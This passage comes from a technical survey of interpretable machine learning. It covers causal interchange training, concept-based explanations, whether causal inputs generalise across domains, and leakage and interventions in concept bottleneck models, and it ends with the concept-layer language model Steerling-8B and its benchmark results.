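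A network trained on images with digits pasted into new corners, with answers from the same causal model, scored 90.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the knowledge in the causal model, however the researchers supplied it. But on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, a network trained with altered sentences added to the data gave nearly perfect answers and still failed most swaps. Interchange training gave nearly perfect results on both the answers and the swaps. A network can thus learn the right answers from a causal model without adopting its structure.

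The method does not always succeed. On a task of following commands in a grid, the network completed only 10% of the commands that needed longer sequences of actions than it had seen, and 26% when an additional training objective was used. The designer also has to choose which internal values should represent which variable. In the digit task, values close to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different choices can give different results.

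The main limitation is that someone has to write the causal model, and the guarantee is only that the network matches it. A network trained on a causal model in which coughing causes cancer would match that model just as well.

### Making active concepts carry the effect

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes CCW-Net, a method that needs labels for the concepts but no causal model of how they relate. It converts a trained network's last hidden values into one vector for each concept, then computes a new output from these vectors alone. A vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can show what form the concept takes.

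Training rewards accuracy on the task and the concepts, along with necessity, sufficiency and independence. Necessity means that switching on an absent concept should not change the output. Sufficiency means that adding up the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should be enough to produce the right output. Independence means that the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total effect.

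The necessity condition seems hard to satisfy fully. A car turning left should still turn left if someone switches on the concept "right", and a car turning right should still turn right if someone switches on "left". But the network receives nearly the same pair of concepts in both cases.

Rountree and colleagues then measured how much of the effect on the output came from concepts that were actually present. They used a flight simulator in which one aircraft follows another and two of four concepts (such as "climb") are present at a time. The share was 94.5% for their method and 50.0% for an earlier one, CW-Net, which is what spreading the effect evenly over all four concepts would give. Yet CW-Net identified the concepts nearly as well, so accurate concept predictions are poor evidence that the output depends on them.

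The same network without the three training conditions reached 88.1%, so much of the improvement came from the architecture. In a driving game, the network scored 89.8% with the conditions and 87.5% without them. CW-Net scored only 33.1% in the game, but its average squared error in imitating the original driver was 0.0015, compared with 0.042 for CCW-Net. Rountree and colleagues report that both networks could complete the track, but a 28-fold increase in error might matter more in a real vehicle.

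Wrong concept labels did more damage than missing ones. The share fell from 97.3% to 93.3% in a separate set of runs when only a tenth of the flight data had concept labels. It fell to 71.6% when a tenth of the labels were wrong, while accuracy on the concepts hardly changed.

Rountree and colleagues say explicitly that their causal claims are about the model, not the world. In the cancer example, CCW-Net could ensure that the concept "coughing" actually affects the score when it is present. This would make the explanation more faithful, but it would not be evidence that coughing causes cancer.

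### Causes against all available inputs

The strongest practical argument for causal inputs is that predictors using them should keep working when conditions change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, such as different US states, so they could train a model in some and test it in others. For each task, they selected the inputs they were confident influence the outcome, and a wider set that added inputs that arguably do. They then compared models using each set with models using all the inputs.

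Models given all the inputs predicted better than models given only the causal ones, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones. The first version of *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* reports that this held without exception, and that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy in new domains. Special methods for causal learning did no better than ordinary models given the causal inputs. Programs that search for causes either failed to run or chose inputs that worked no better than those the researchers selected.

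Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks, including predicting hospital readmission, high blood pressure and who receives food stamps. The table shows average percentage accuracy in new domains.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
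| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

With boosted trees, accuracy fell by 11.3 points between the old and new domains when the model used only the causal inputs and by 8.2 points when it used all inputs, so the causal model was both less accurate and less stable. But nearly all the gain from using more inputs came from those that are arguably causes. Adding the rest raised accuracy by 0.3 points with boosted trees and lowered it by about half a point with the neural network. The result is stronger evidence against using only a short list of undisputed causes than it is for using effects and accidental correlates.

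Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders that differ between domains. A state's economic policy, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Suppose an outcome equals X − 2U, where X is a recorded cause and U is hidden. In one state U is 0 and X is close to 0, and in another U is 5 and X is close to 5. The outcome is about 0 in the first state and −5 in the second. A model that has only X learns that the outcome falls by about 1 for each unit of X, although within each state it rises by 1. If the data include a variable Z that closely tracks U but has no causal effect, a model with both X and Z can learn X − 2Z, which also holds in a third state.

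This shows how non-causal inputs can help, but the evidence that it explains the 16 tasks is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden confounding from changes in the data between domains, including changes in how the outcome depends on the recorded inputs. Such changes can have other causes, such as differences between states in food stamp eligibility rules, which alter the outcome directly. Their measure of this dependence also looks unreliable, because it is about 2 on seven of the eight datasets but cannot exceed 1 bit when the outcome is yes or no. They asked GPT-4o for examples of possible confounders.

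*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a different reply to Nastl and Hardt. It reports that several of the inputs they classed as causal had changed their relation to the outcome between domains, while some non-causal inputs had stayed stable. On this view, their study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed, and does not test what happens when they hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less useful to a designer, who seldom knows beforehand whether the assumptions will hold in the next domain.

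Whether choosing inputs causally helps also depends on the kind of change. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) argues that it may help when the correlations between inputs change, such as when moving from an observational study of lung cancer to a clinical trial. Cough medicine is another such case, because it breaks the link between cancer and coughing but leaves the effect of smoking intact. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), which learns short rules from inputs with stable relations to the outcome, accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for understanding.

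None of the 16 tasks involved predicting what would happen if someone changed an input, which a structural causal model can do but a purely predictive one cannot. An insurer forecasting next year's cancer cases in an unchanged population has good reason to use coughing as an input. But a doctor advising a patient on how to avoid cancer needs to know that coughing is only a symptom, which a high score on a prediction test does not show.

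## Making a model predict through named concepts

A knee X-ray contains far more pixel values than anyone could reason about, so radiologists grade arthritis from a few findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. Designers can give a model the same structure by making it compute a short list of named variables and base its output on those alone. This abstraction discards detail so that people can follow the computation. A concept bottleneck model works like the breast cancer scorecards, except that a neural network supplies the findings instead of a radiologist.

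### From input to concepts to output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard design. A function g turns the input x into one value for each concept, and a function f turns those values into the output:

prediction = f(g(x))

Each training example needs a label for every concept as well as for the output. A designer can convert almost any network to this form by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss for concept errors.

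Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images while f learns to predict the output from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ · Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

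where L_Y is the loss on the output, L_C the loss on a concept, and cᵢⱼ the true value of concept j in example i. The number λ sets the price of concept errors. At zero, the concept labels have no effect and the result is an ordinary network. A very large λ amounts to sequential training.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model uses two concepts to decide whether a knee has severe arthritis:

score = 3 · (bone spur) + 2 · (narrowed joint) − 2.5

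For one X-ray, g outputs 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.4 for a narrowed joint. The score is 2.7 + 0.8 − 2.5 = 1.0, which a logistic function turns into a 73% probability of severe arthritis. A radiologist can see that the spur contributed most. If she recognises the supposed spur as a flaw in the image, she can set its value to 0. The score becomes 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7, and the probability falls to 15%.

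Koh and colleagues point out that such a correction can improve the prediction even if the concept is only a symptom, like the cough in the cancer example.

### The original results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee error below is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

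| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network. It did reduce accuracy on the bird task, but joint training recovered most of the loss. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for probes used to recover the same concepts from the ordinary network.

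To simulate an expert, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation assumes an expert who never makes a mistake, and it does not test whether real doctors would find the right concepts to correct. Independent training gained the most when all the concepts were replaced, because its f had been trained on true values. In a joint model with λ as low as 0.01, correcting the knee concepts slightly increased the error.

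The knee model's f was a small neural network, so a reader could see the concepts but not easily see how f combined them. Corrections helped less when the researchers replaced f with a single weighted sum, and they could not explain why.

They also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own kind of scenery in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against varied scenery in training. The background is therefore a poorer clue to the concept than to the species.

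### How a value carries more than its name says

A concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the digits can carry information that the name does not mention. This is leakage. Suppose two species both have black wings, and g gives the concept "black wings" a value of 0.90 for one species and 0.91 for the other. The final step can then use

score for the second species = 1,000 · (black wings − 0.905)

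The score is −5 for the first species and +5 for the second, enough to tell them apart with over 99% confidence. The concept loss, −log(value), hardly changes, from 0.105 to 0.094, while the species loss falls from 0.69, the loss for random guessing, to 0.007. Joint training therefore strongly favors such a code. In practice no single weight has to be so large, because the information can be spread across many concepts.

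A reader would take 0.90 and 0.91 for slightly different degrees of confidence about the wings. Corrections also fail, because when an expert sets the value to 1 to confirm that the wings are black, the score jumps to 95 and the model predicts the second species whichever bird is in the picture.

Separate training does not prevent this. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so the true labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network still predicted this from the first network's two concept values with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The values partly tracked the main way the images differed from each other,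 and that difference alone was enough to predict odd or even 86% of the time.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had only two of the concepts. When those two agree, which happens half the time, they determine the label. Otherwise, the label is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best possible AUC from the two concepts' true values is therefore 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its values for the two concepts also carried information about the third. Adding a spare, unlabelled neuron did not reliably help, because the model did not consistently represent the missing concept there.

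### Measuring leakage and enforcing the bottleneck

According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly hurt a model's performance. The usual test is whether predicted concepts reveal more about the label than true ones could. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

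max( model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0 )

Suppose T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are equally common, and the only concept that describes them is "top". A model that predicts only from whether a garment is a top can classify at most a third of them correctly, so a model that scored 90% would have a leakage of 57 points.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that leakage follows from the design. The concept loss requires each value to contain its concept, but nothing prevents it from containing other information. A value could in principle encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

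They left some attributes off the concept list and measured how much the model's internal values reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the true concepts revealed. They then added a third loss, which pulls the internal value for a yes-or-no concept towards +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. This pulls any two birds with black wings towards the same value for that concept. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck, one trained with this loss at its strictest, and one that rounds every concept to 0 or 1 before predicting the output.

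| Percent | Simple shapes | Everyday objects | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Leakage, strict penalty | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Accuracy, rounded concepts | 29.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 89.9 |
| Accuracy, strict penalty | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

The listed concepts predicted the simple shapes poorly, so the ordinary bottleneck's perfect score there must have come almost entirely from leakage. That perfect score disappeared with either rounding or the penalty. On the other tasks, rounding lowered the score by one to five points.

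The remedy is less convincing on photographs. For everyday objects, the strict penalty reduced accuracy by more than three points but the measured leakage by less than one. The leakage measure also covers only the attributes that the researchers chose to leave out. On the simple shapes, a mild penalty reduced measured leakage to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%. Either very little leakage was enough to maintain that accuracy, or information was leaking in a form that the measure missed.

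Rounding has other drawbacks. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that when f learns only from true 0s and 1s, it cannot adapt to g's typical mistakes. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore kept the rounded concepts but added a separate channel for other information the model needed, and let each concept's prediction depend on the others. Rounding also doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a good deal of information about the images.

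### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026), a position paper, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and few people will use it.

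The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The leaked information must cover what the image reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts (sufficiency). The model's information about each listed concept must be in the part that a correction changes (localisation). To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises mistakes the model makes when all the listed concepts are set to their true values.

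The main experiment cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22. One model, trained with the extra loss, used these 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed values. It predicted the concepts about as well (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939) and gained more from corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two bottlenecks trained with different random seeds (4.45). Without the extra loss, they shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts much as the strict one does, and asks in what measurable sense it is less interpretable.

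One answer is that the largest weights may not account for most of the prediction. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and something outside the 22 concepts must explain a gain of nearly 26 points. The paper replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. This seems wrong for a strict bottleneck. It often predicts the wrong bird, but its concepts still account for everything it predicts.

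The two positions differ less than they seem to if we know how much of a prediction comes from unnamed information. Madsen and colleagues allow an interpretable model to have an unexplained remainder as long as its makers report how large it is. Kalampalikis and colleagues propose a measure of how much predictions depend on the unnamed channel, and train the model to rely on that channel less. A doctor could then handle a diagnosis that rests mostly on named findings differently from one that does not.

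### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Unnamed values can also interfere with corrections. A knee model might add two grades for a bone spur and two for an unnamed value. If its spur detector often misses small spurs, training may make the unnamed value respond to them. For a knee with a small spur that the detector misses, the spur concept is 0 and the unnamed value is 1, so the model predicts the correct grade of 2. If a radiologist notices the missed spur and sets the concept to 1, the unnamed value stays at 1 and the predicted grade rises to 4, above the scale's maximum of 3.

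In October, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage do not rule out such harm. They constructed cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, yet replacing a wrong concept with the true one increases the error by any chosen amount. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the result is both a revision of the June argument and a criticism of it.

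The proof shows that harm is possible but not how common it is. To find out, the researchers drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts each and trained models with unnamed values on every list. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the loss from June, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average error slightly, as intended. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error rose above its starting level at some point along the way. This matters because a busy expert will correct two or three concepts and rarely all 50.

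Verghese and colleagues therefore added another loss, which penalises any increase in error when one more concept is corrected:

max( loss after the correction − loss before it, 0 )

This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. That share counts loss increases of any size, and most were tiny. The worst stage raised the average loss by 0.0054 with the June loss alone and 0.0004 with both. These are averages over many birds, so they can hide a few predictions that a correction made much worse.

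Harm was more common when the 50 listed concepts were less informative about the species, presumably because the model then depended more on the unnamed values, which a correction does not update.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Most of this evidence comes from the same bird photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, also from October, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers using only the concept labels that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas published bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict ceiling, because only one person annotated each picture and a yes-or-no label cannot record how curved a beak is.

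Part of the explanation is that Koh and colleagues, to reduce noise, gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. A crow photographed from the front then has the label for its tail even if the tail is out of sight. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that gets 95% or more of them right must therefore be inferring some concepts from the species, which reverses the intended order. The low concept error in the original bird experiment is weak evidence that the model recognised wings and beaks. The knee results do not have this problem, since each X-ray had its own concept labels.

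Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the picture could affect each concept score and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores alone.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
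| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carried about as much information about the species as the annotations did. The researchers infer that most of the surplus information comes from outside a local patch. Some of the drop must occur because a small patch also hides a bird's size and overall shape, and the researchers caution that changing the network may have altered more than the patch size. Joint training with the same patches raised species accuracy to about 55% but cut concept accuracy to 70.6%, which is consistent with leakage arising from the loss function.

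Even a local score can depend on the wrong part of the bird. When the model had learned from species-wide labels, the patch behind a head concept was near the head 80% of the time, but the patch behind a body concept was near the body only 18% of the time. It was often on the head instead, which is a good clue to the species. Labels for individual photographs gave more balanced results, with 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already shown examples in which concepts such as wing pattern used the whole bird.

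The last test was to blur the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area had half that effect. But the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would have missed most of what changed inside the model.

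Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign, but want researchers to find its source before attributing a model's accuracy to its concepts. This requirement is reasonable, and the 73.3% result in the June paper does not meet it because the experiment did not establish what the 500 unnamed values contained.

### Experts, language models and discovered concepts

The knee concepts came from a grading scale that radiologists already used. Few tasks have such a list, and paying experts to label thousands of examples is expensive. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes two cheaper sources. A designer can ask a language model which features distinguish the classes, then use a model trained on images and captions to score each image for each feature. Alternatively, a program can find recurring features inside an existing network,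 for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and then name them. Features found this way have the advantage of being present in the images, but this approach can miss context and abstract relations.

Lists from language models have a surprising weakness. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, and the resulting models still classified over 85% of pictures correctly on a benchmark with 100 classes. Many of these designs compute the concepts as weighted sums of the network's hidden values, and the output as a weighted sum of the concepts. Suppose there are two hidden values and two "concepts" with nonsense names:

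psybx = h₁ + h₂

ukwny = h₁ − h₂

The final step can recover h₁ exactly as 0.5 · psybx + 0.5 · ukwny. With enough concepts, the output can be any weighted sum of the hidden values, so the names don't restrict it.

Tapli and colleagues insert a ReLU layer before the concepts, which breaks this algebra. They overstate its effect when they say that it forces predictions to pass through the concepts, because the network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on digits also had ReLU layers and its concept values still leaked information. Tapli and colleagues take a more useful precaution before training, when they check whether each picture activates a few concepts on the list strongly, which tends to happen when the list is relevant, or many of them weakly.

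*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes testing a trained model by replacing every predicted concept with its true value. Accuracy rose in three models that use rounded concepts, but fell sharply in one that uses concepts from a language model, because its final step had been using information about the class contained in the exact predicted values.

### Concepts that go together

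An ordinary bottleneck predicts each concept separately, although many are related. Some exclude each other, like the possible colours of a bird's tail, and others tend to occur together, like the colours of its breast and underparts. An expert who corrects one concept therefore has to correct the related ones by hand, or leave the model with a combination that was not in its training data.

Designers who know how the concepts relate can build those relations into the model. Kalampalikis and colleagues let the designer specify which concepts exclude, imply or merely accompany each other, and which of them may affect each output. The network leaves the remaining pairs unconnected. Only the concept "top" can affect the class "T-shirt", for example, so a person tracing an error in that class has one concept to check. Causal graphs, such as the one in C²BM, are a stricter version of the same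 idea.

A model can also learn the relations between concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats the concept scores, before they become probabilities, as jointly normally distributed. If two scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, a correction that raises one by 2 raises the expected value of the other by 1.6. Unlike in C²BM, correcting an effect also updates its causes.

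Marcou and colleagues extend the method to unnamed values. In the knee example, the unnamed value tends to be high when the spur detector has missed something, so it is negatively correlated with the spur score. Raising the spur score would therefore lower the unnamed value and reduce the double counting. The extension only works for unnamed values that are related to the concepts, but an unnamed value that merely repeated the concepts would add nothing.

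They tested the model on shortened lists, with 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 concepts for other animals. It was more accurate than the models they compared it with, and corrections remained effective. But like the June paper's, their training loss covers only the case where every concept has been corrected. Verghese and colleagues found that this leaves many partial corrections harmful. Updating the unnamed values may prevent some of that harm, though a correlation learned from typical cases could push them the wrong way in an unusual one.

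## Concept layers in large language models

The bird benchmark has 112 concepts. A language model can write about almost anything, so it needs a far longer list, and its training text is too large to label by hand. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts in a layer just before its output. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first language model that can trace any token to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to training data.

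Most of the evidence comes from the technical report by Madsen and colleagues, first published in June. The company has a commercial interest in the results. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) present an invitation-only chatbot platform that runs on Steerling-8B and ask interested companies to become partners.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues cut 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage for features such as subject, purpose and tone, producing about 500 million tags. The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters of similar meaning, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Adding short lists of concepts for tone, demographic groups and safety topics brought the total to 33,732. The team then trained a smaller network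 to assign these concepts and used it to label the full training text, about 11 billion passages.

The labels are noisy. A judge model gave the network's labels on new passages an average rating of 2.94, where 1 means the concept is absent and 3 means it is moderately present.

To check the names, the team showed people only the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. Across 100 concepts, people rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, people rated the software's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. The names therefore suit the labelled text fairly well, but the study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show what that model's own variables represent.

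### Splitting the hidden state into three parts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in, in any order, where most language models write one token at a time from left to right. For each position, 32 layers compute a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h by the output weights straight away. Steerling-8B first writes it as a sum:

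h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by that concept's activation. A direction is a list of 4,096 numbers set by training, and an activation is a number between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 discovered concepts, which training forms without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode as examples of discovered concepts. The remainder is ε. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones.

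The score for a token y is the hidden state multiplied by that token's output weights w, so it splits the same way:

score(y) = k · w + u · w + ε · w

Suppose the hidden state has three numbers, (1.6, 0.5, 0.1). A named concept, "sailing", has the direction (2, 0, 0) and an activation of 0.8. A discovered concept for British spelling has the direction (0, 1, 0) and an activation of 0.5. The remainder is (0, 0, 0.1). The output weights are (1.5, 1, 1) for "harbour", (1.5, −1, 1) for "harbor" and (1.5, 1, −1) for "harbours".

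| Word | Sailing | British spelling | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| harbor | 2.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| harbours | 2.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.8 |

"Sailing" contributes the most to every score, but it contributes the same amount to all three, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It would matter in a comparison with an unrelated word such as "carpet". The remainder makes up only 3% of the score for "harbour", but it alone puts the singular ahead of the plural.

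Because ε is defined as whatever is left over, the three parts would add up to h in any network, even if the concepts were random directions. Madsen and colleagues therefore use training to make the concepts carry information. The model has to match the concept labels as well as predict the masked tokens. The discovered concepts have to reconstruct what the named ones leave out, and a penalty discourages overlap between the two. Training also randomly drops some of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

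### Five conditions for an interpretable model

The architecture guarantees only some of the five conditions that Madsen and colleagues set for an inherently interpretable model.

| Condition | Meaning | Status in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation help to compute the output | Holds by construction |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how far a change will move the output | Holds by construction for changes made inside the concept layer |
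| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of change | Depends on the training |
| Interpretation | Each variable's description is accurate | Needs measurement |
| Coverage | The described variables account for a stated share of the output, and the makers report the rest | Needs measurement |

In the example, halving the activation of "sailing" lowers each score by exactly 1.2, but only if the software keeps the remainder ε at its old value. If it recalculated ε as whatever was left over, ε would absorb the change and the scores would stay the same. The prediction is exact only for the scores at that position. If the change leads to a different word, it can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

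Guide Labs also steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state in several earlier layers. The later layers transform what was added, so the simple sum no longer predicts the result. After the main training run, this method often worked badly. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strong the steering was. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, because training had never included such additions.

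They then trained it briefly on text with added concepts. A judge model rated, from 0 to 2, how clearly the text expressed the chosen concept and how well written it was. Over the whole second stage of training, the concept rating rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality rating from 0.97 to 1.06. Before that stage, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality, so steering expressed concepts more strongly but produced worse text.

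It is also uncertain whether attributions to the words of the prompt are valid. Most models have no natural way to represent a missing word, but Steerling-8B has the advantage of having learned to treat a mask as an absence of information. However, the attribution method moves gradually from the mask to the actual word and adds up the effects along the way. In training, each position holds either a mask or a word, so the model has not been trained on the blends in between.

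### How much of the output goes through concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as the concepts' share of the total contributions, ignoring their signs. In the example, coverage for "harbour" is 2.9/3.0, or 97%. Coverage averaged 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% for a version trained to follow instructions.

The measure counts named and discovered concepts together. In the example, "sailing" accounts for 80% and British spelling for 17%, but the published averages don't show how much of Steerling-8B's output comes from named concepts. The example also shows that a large share of a score may not help distinguish between the likely words.

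Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the share because it tests the model's answers. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model with no remainder from the start, it did much worse. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, compared with 36% for the same model with a remainder and 25% for guessing. The released model probably works without the remainder because training randomly dropped parts of it. The smaller model's result suggests that the remainder is still useful while a model is learning.

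### Does the cost grow with scale?

A concept layer would be of little use in leading models if its performance penalty grew with model size. Madsen and colleagues compared next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept layer. For each of these four families, they trained models of different sizes at several computing budgets and found the lowest loss for each budget. They conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed penalty across three orders of magnitude of compute.

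The comparison covers a narrower range than this suggests, with compute budgets spanning a factor of 17 for models without the concept layer and 31 for models with it. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, but it has no counterpart of the same size without the layer. The penalty from adding the layer at 8 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation.

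According to the fitted curves, the extra loss from adding the concept layer shrank as compute increased. Ten times as much compute cut the loss of diffusion models by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it. For next-token models, the figures were 13% and 15%. The researchers warn that this narrowing is partly an artefact. They used the same concept list at every size, so the layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B, which put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage. The results are good evidence that the extra loss did not grow within the range tested.

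The small runs also predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. A simpler formula had predicted 2.25.

Four measures of interpretability improved with compute in both families that had concept layers: the accuracy of concept detection, the separation between named and discovered concepts, the concepts' share of the output, and how well each concept's name matched the words it favoured most. On the last measure, a judge model scored Steerling-8B at 3.77 out of 5, close to the predicted 3.87. Larger models were better at detection and separation, while more training text mainly improved the match with names.

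Steerling-8B's average detection loss of 0.002 per concept is less informative than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as in the test of the labelling network, giving every concept the same tiny probability would achieve a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text.

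Results improved across models, but not steadily within a training run. During Steerling-8B's training, the match between concepts and their names peaked in the first third and then slipped, and the separation between named and discovered concepts got worse in the last third. Instruction training worsened the separation further.

### Benchmark results against other models

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. Training compute is given relative to Steerling-8B's. Scores are averages, in percent, across seven benchmarks for base models and six for instruction-trained models.

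| Model | Training compute | Base model | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

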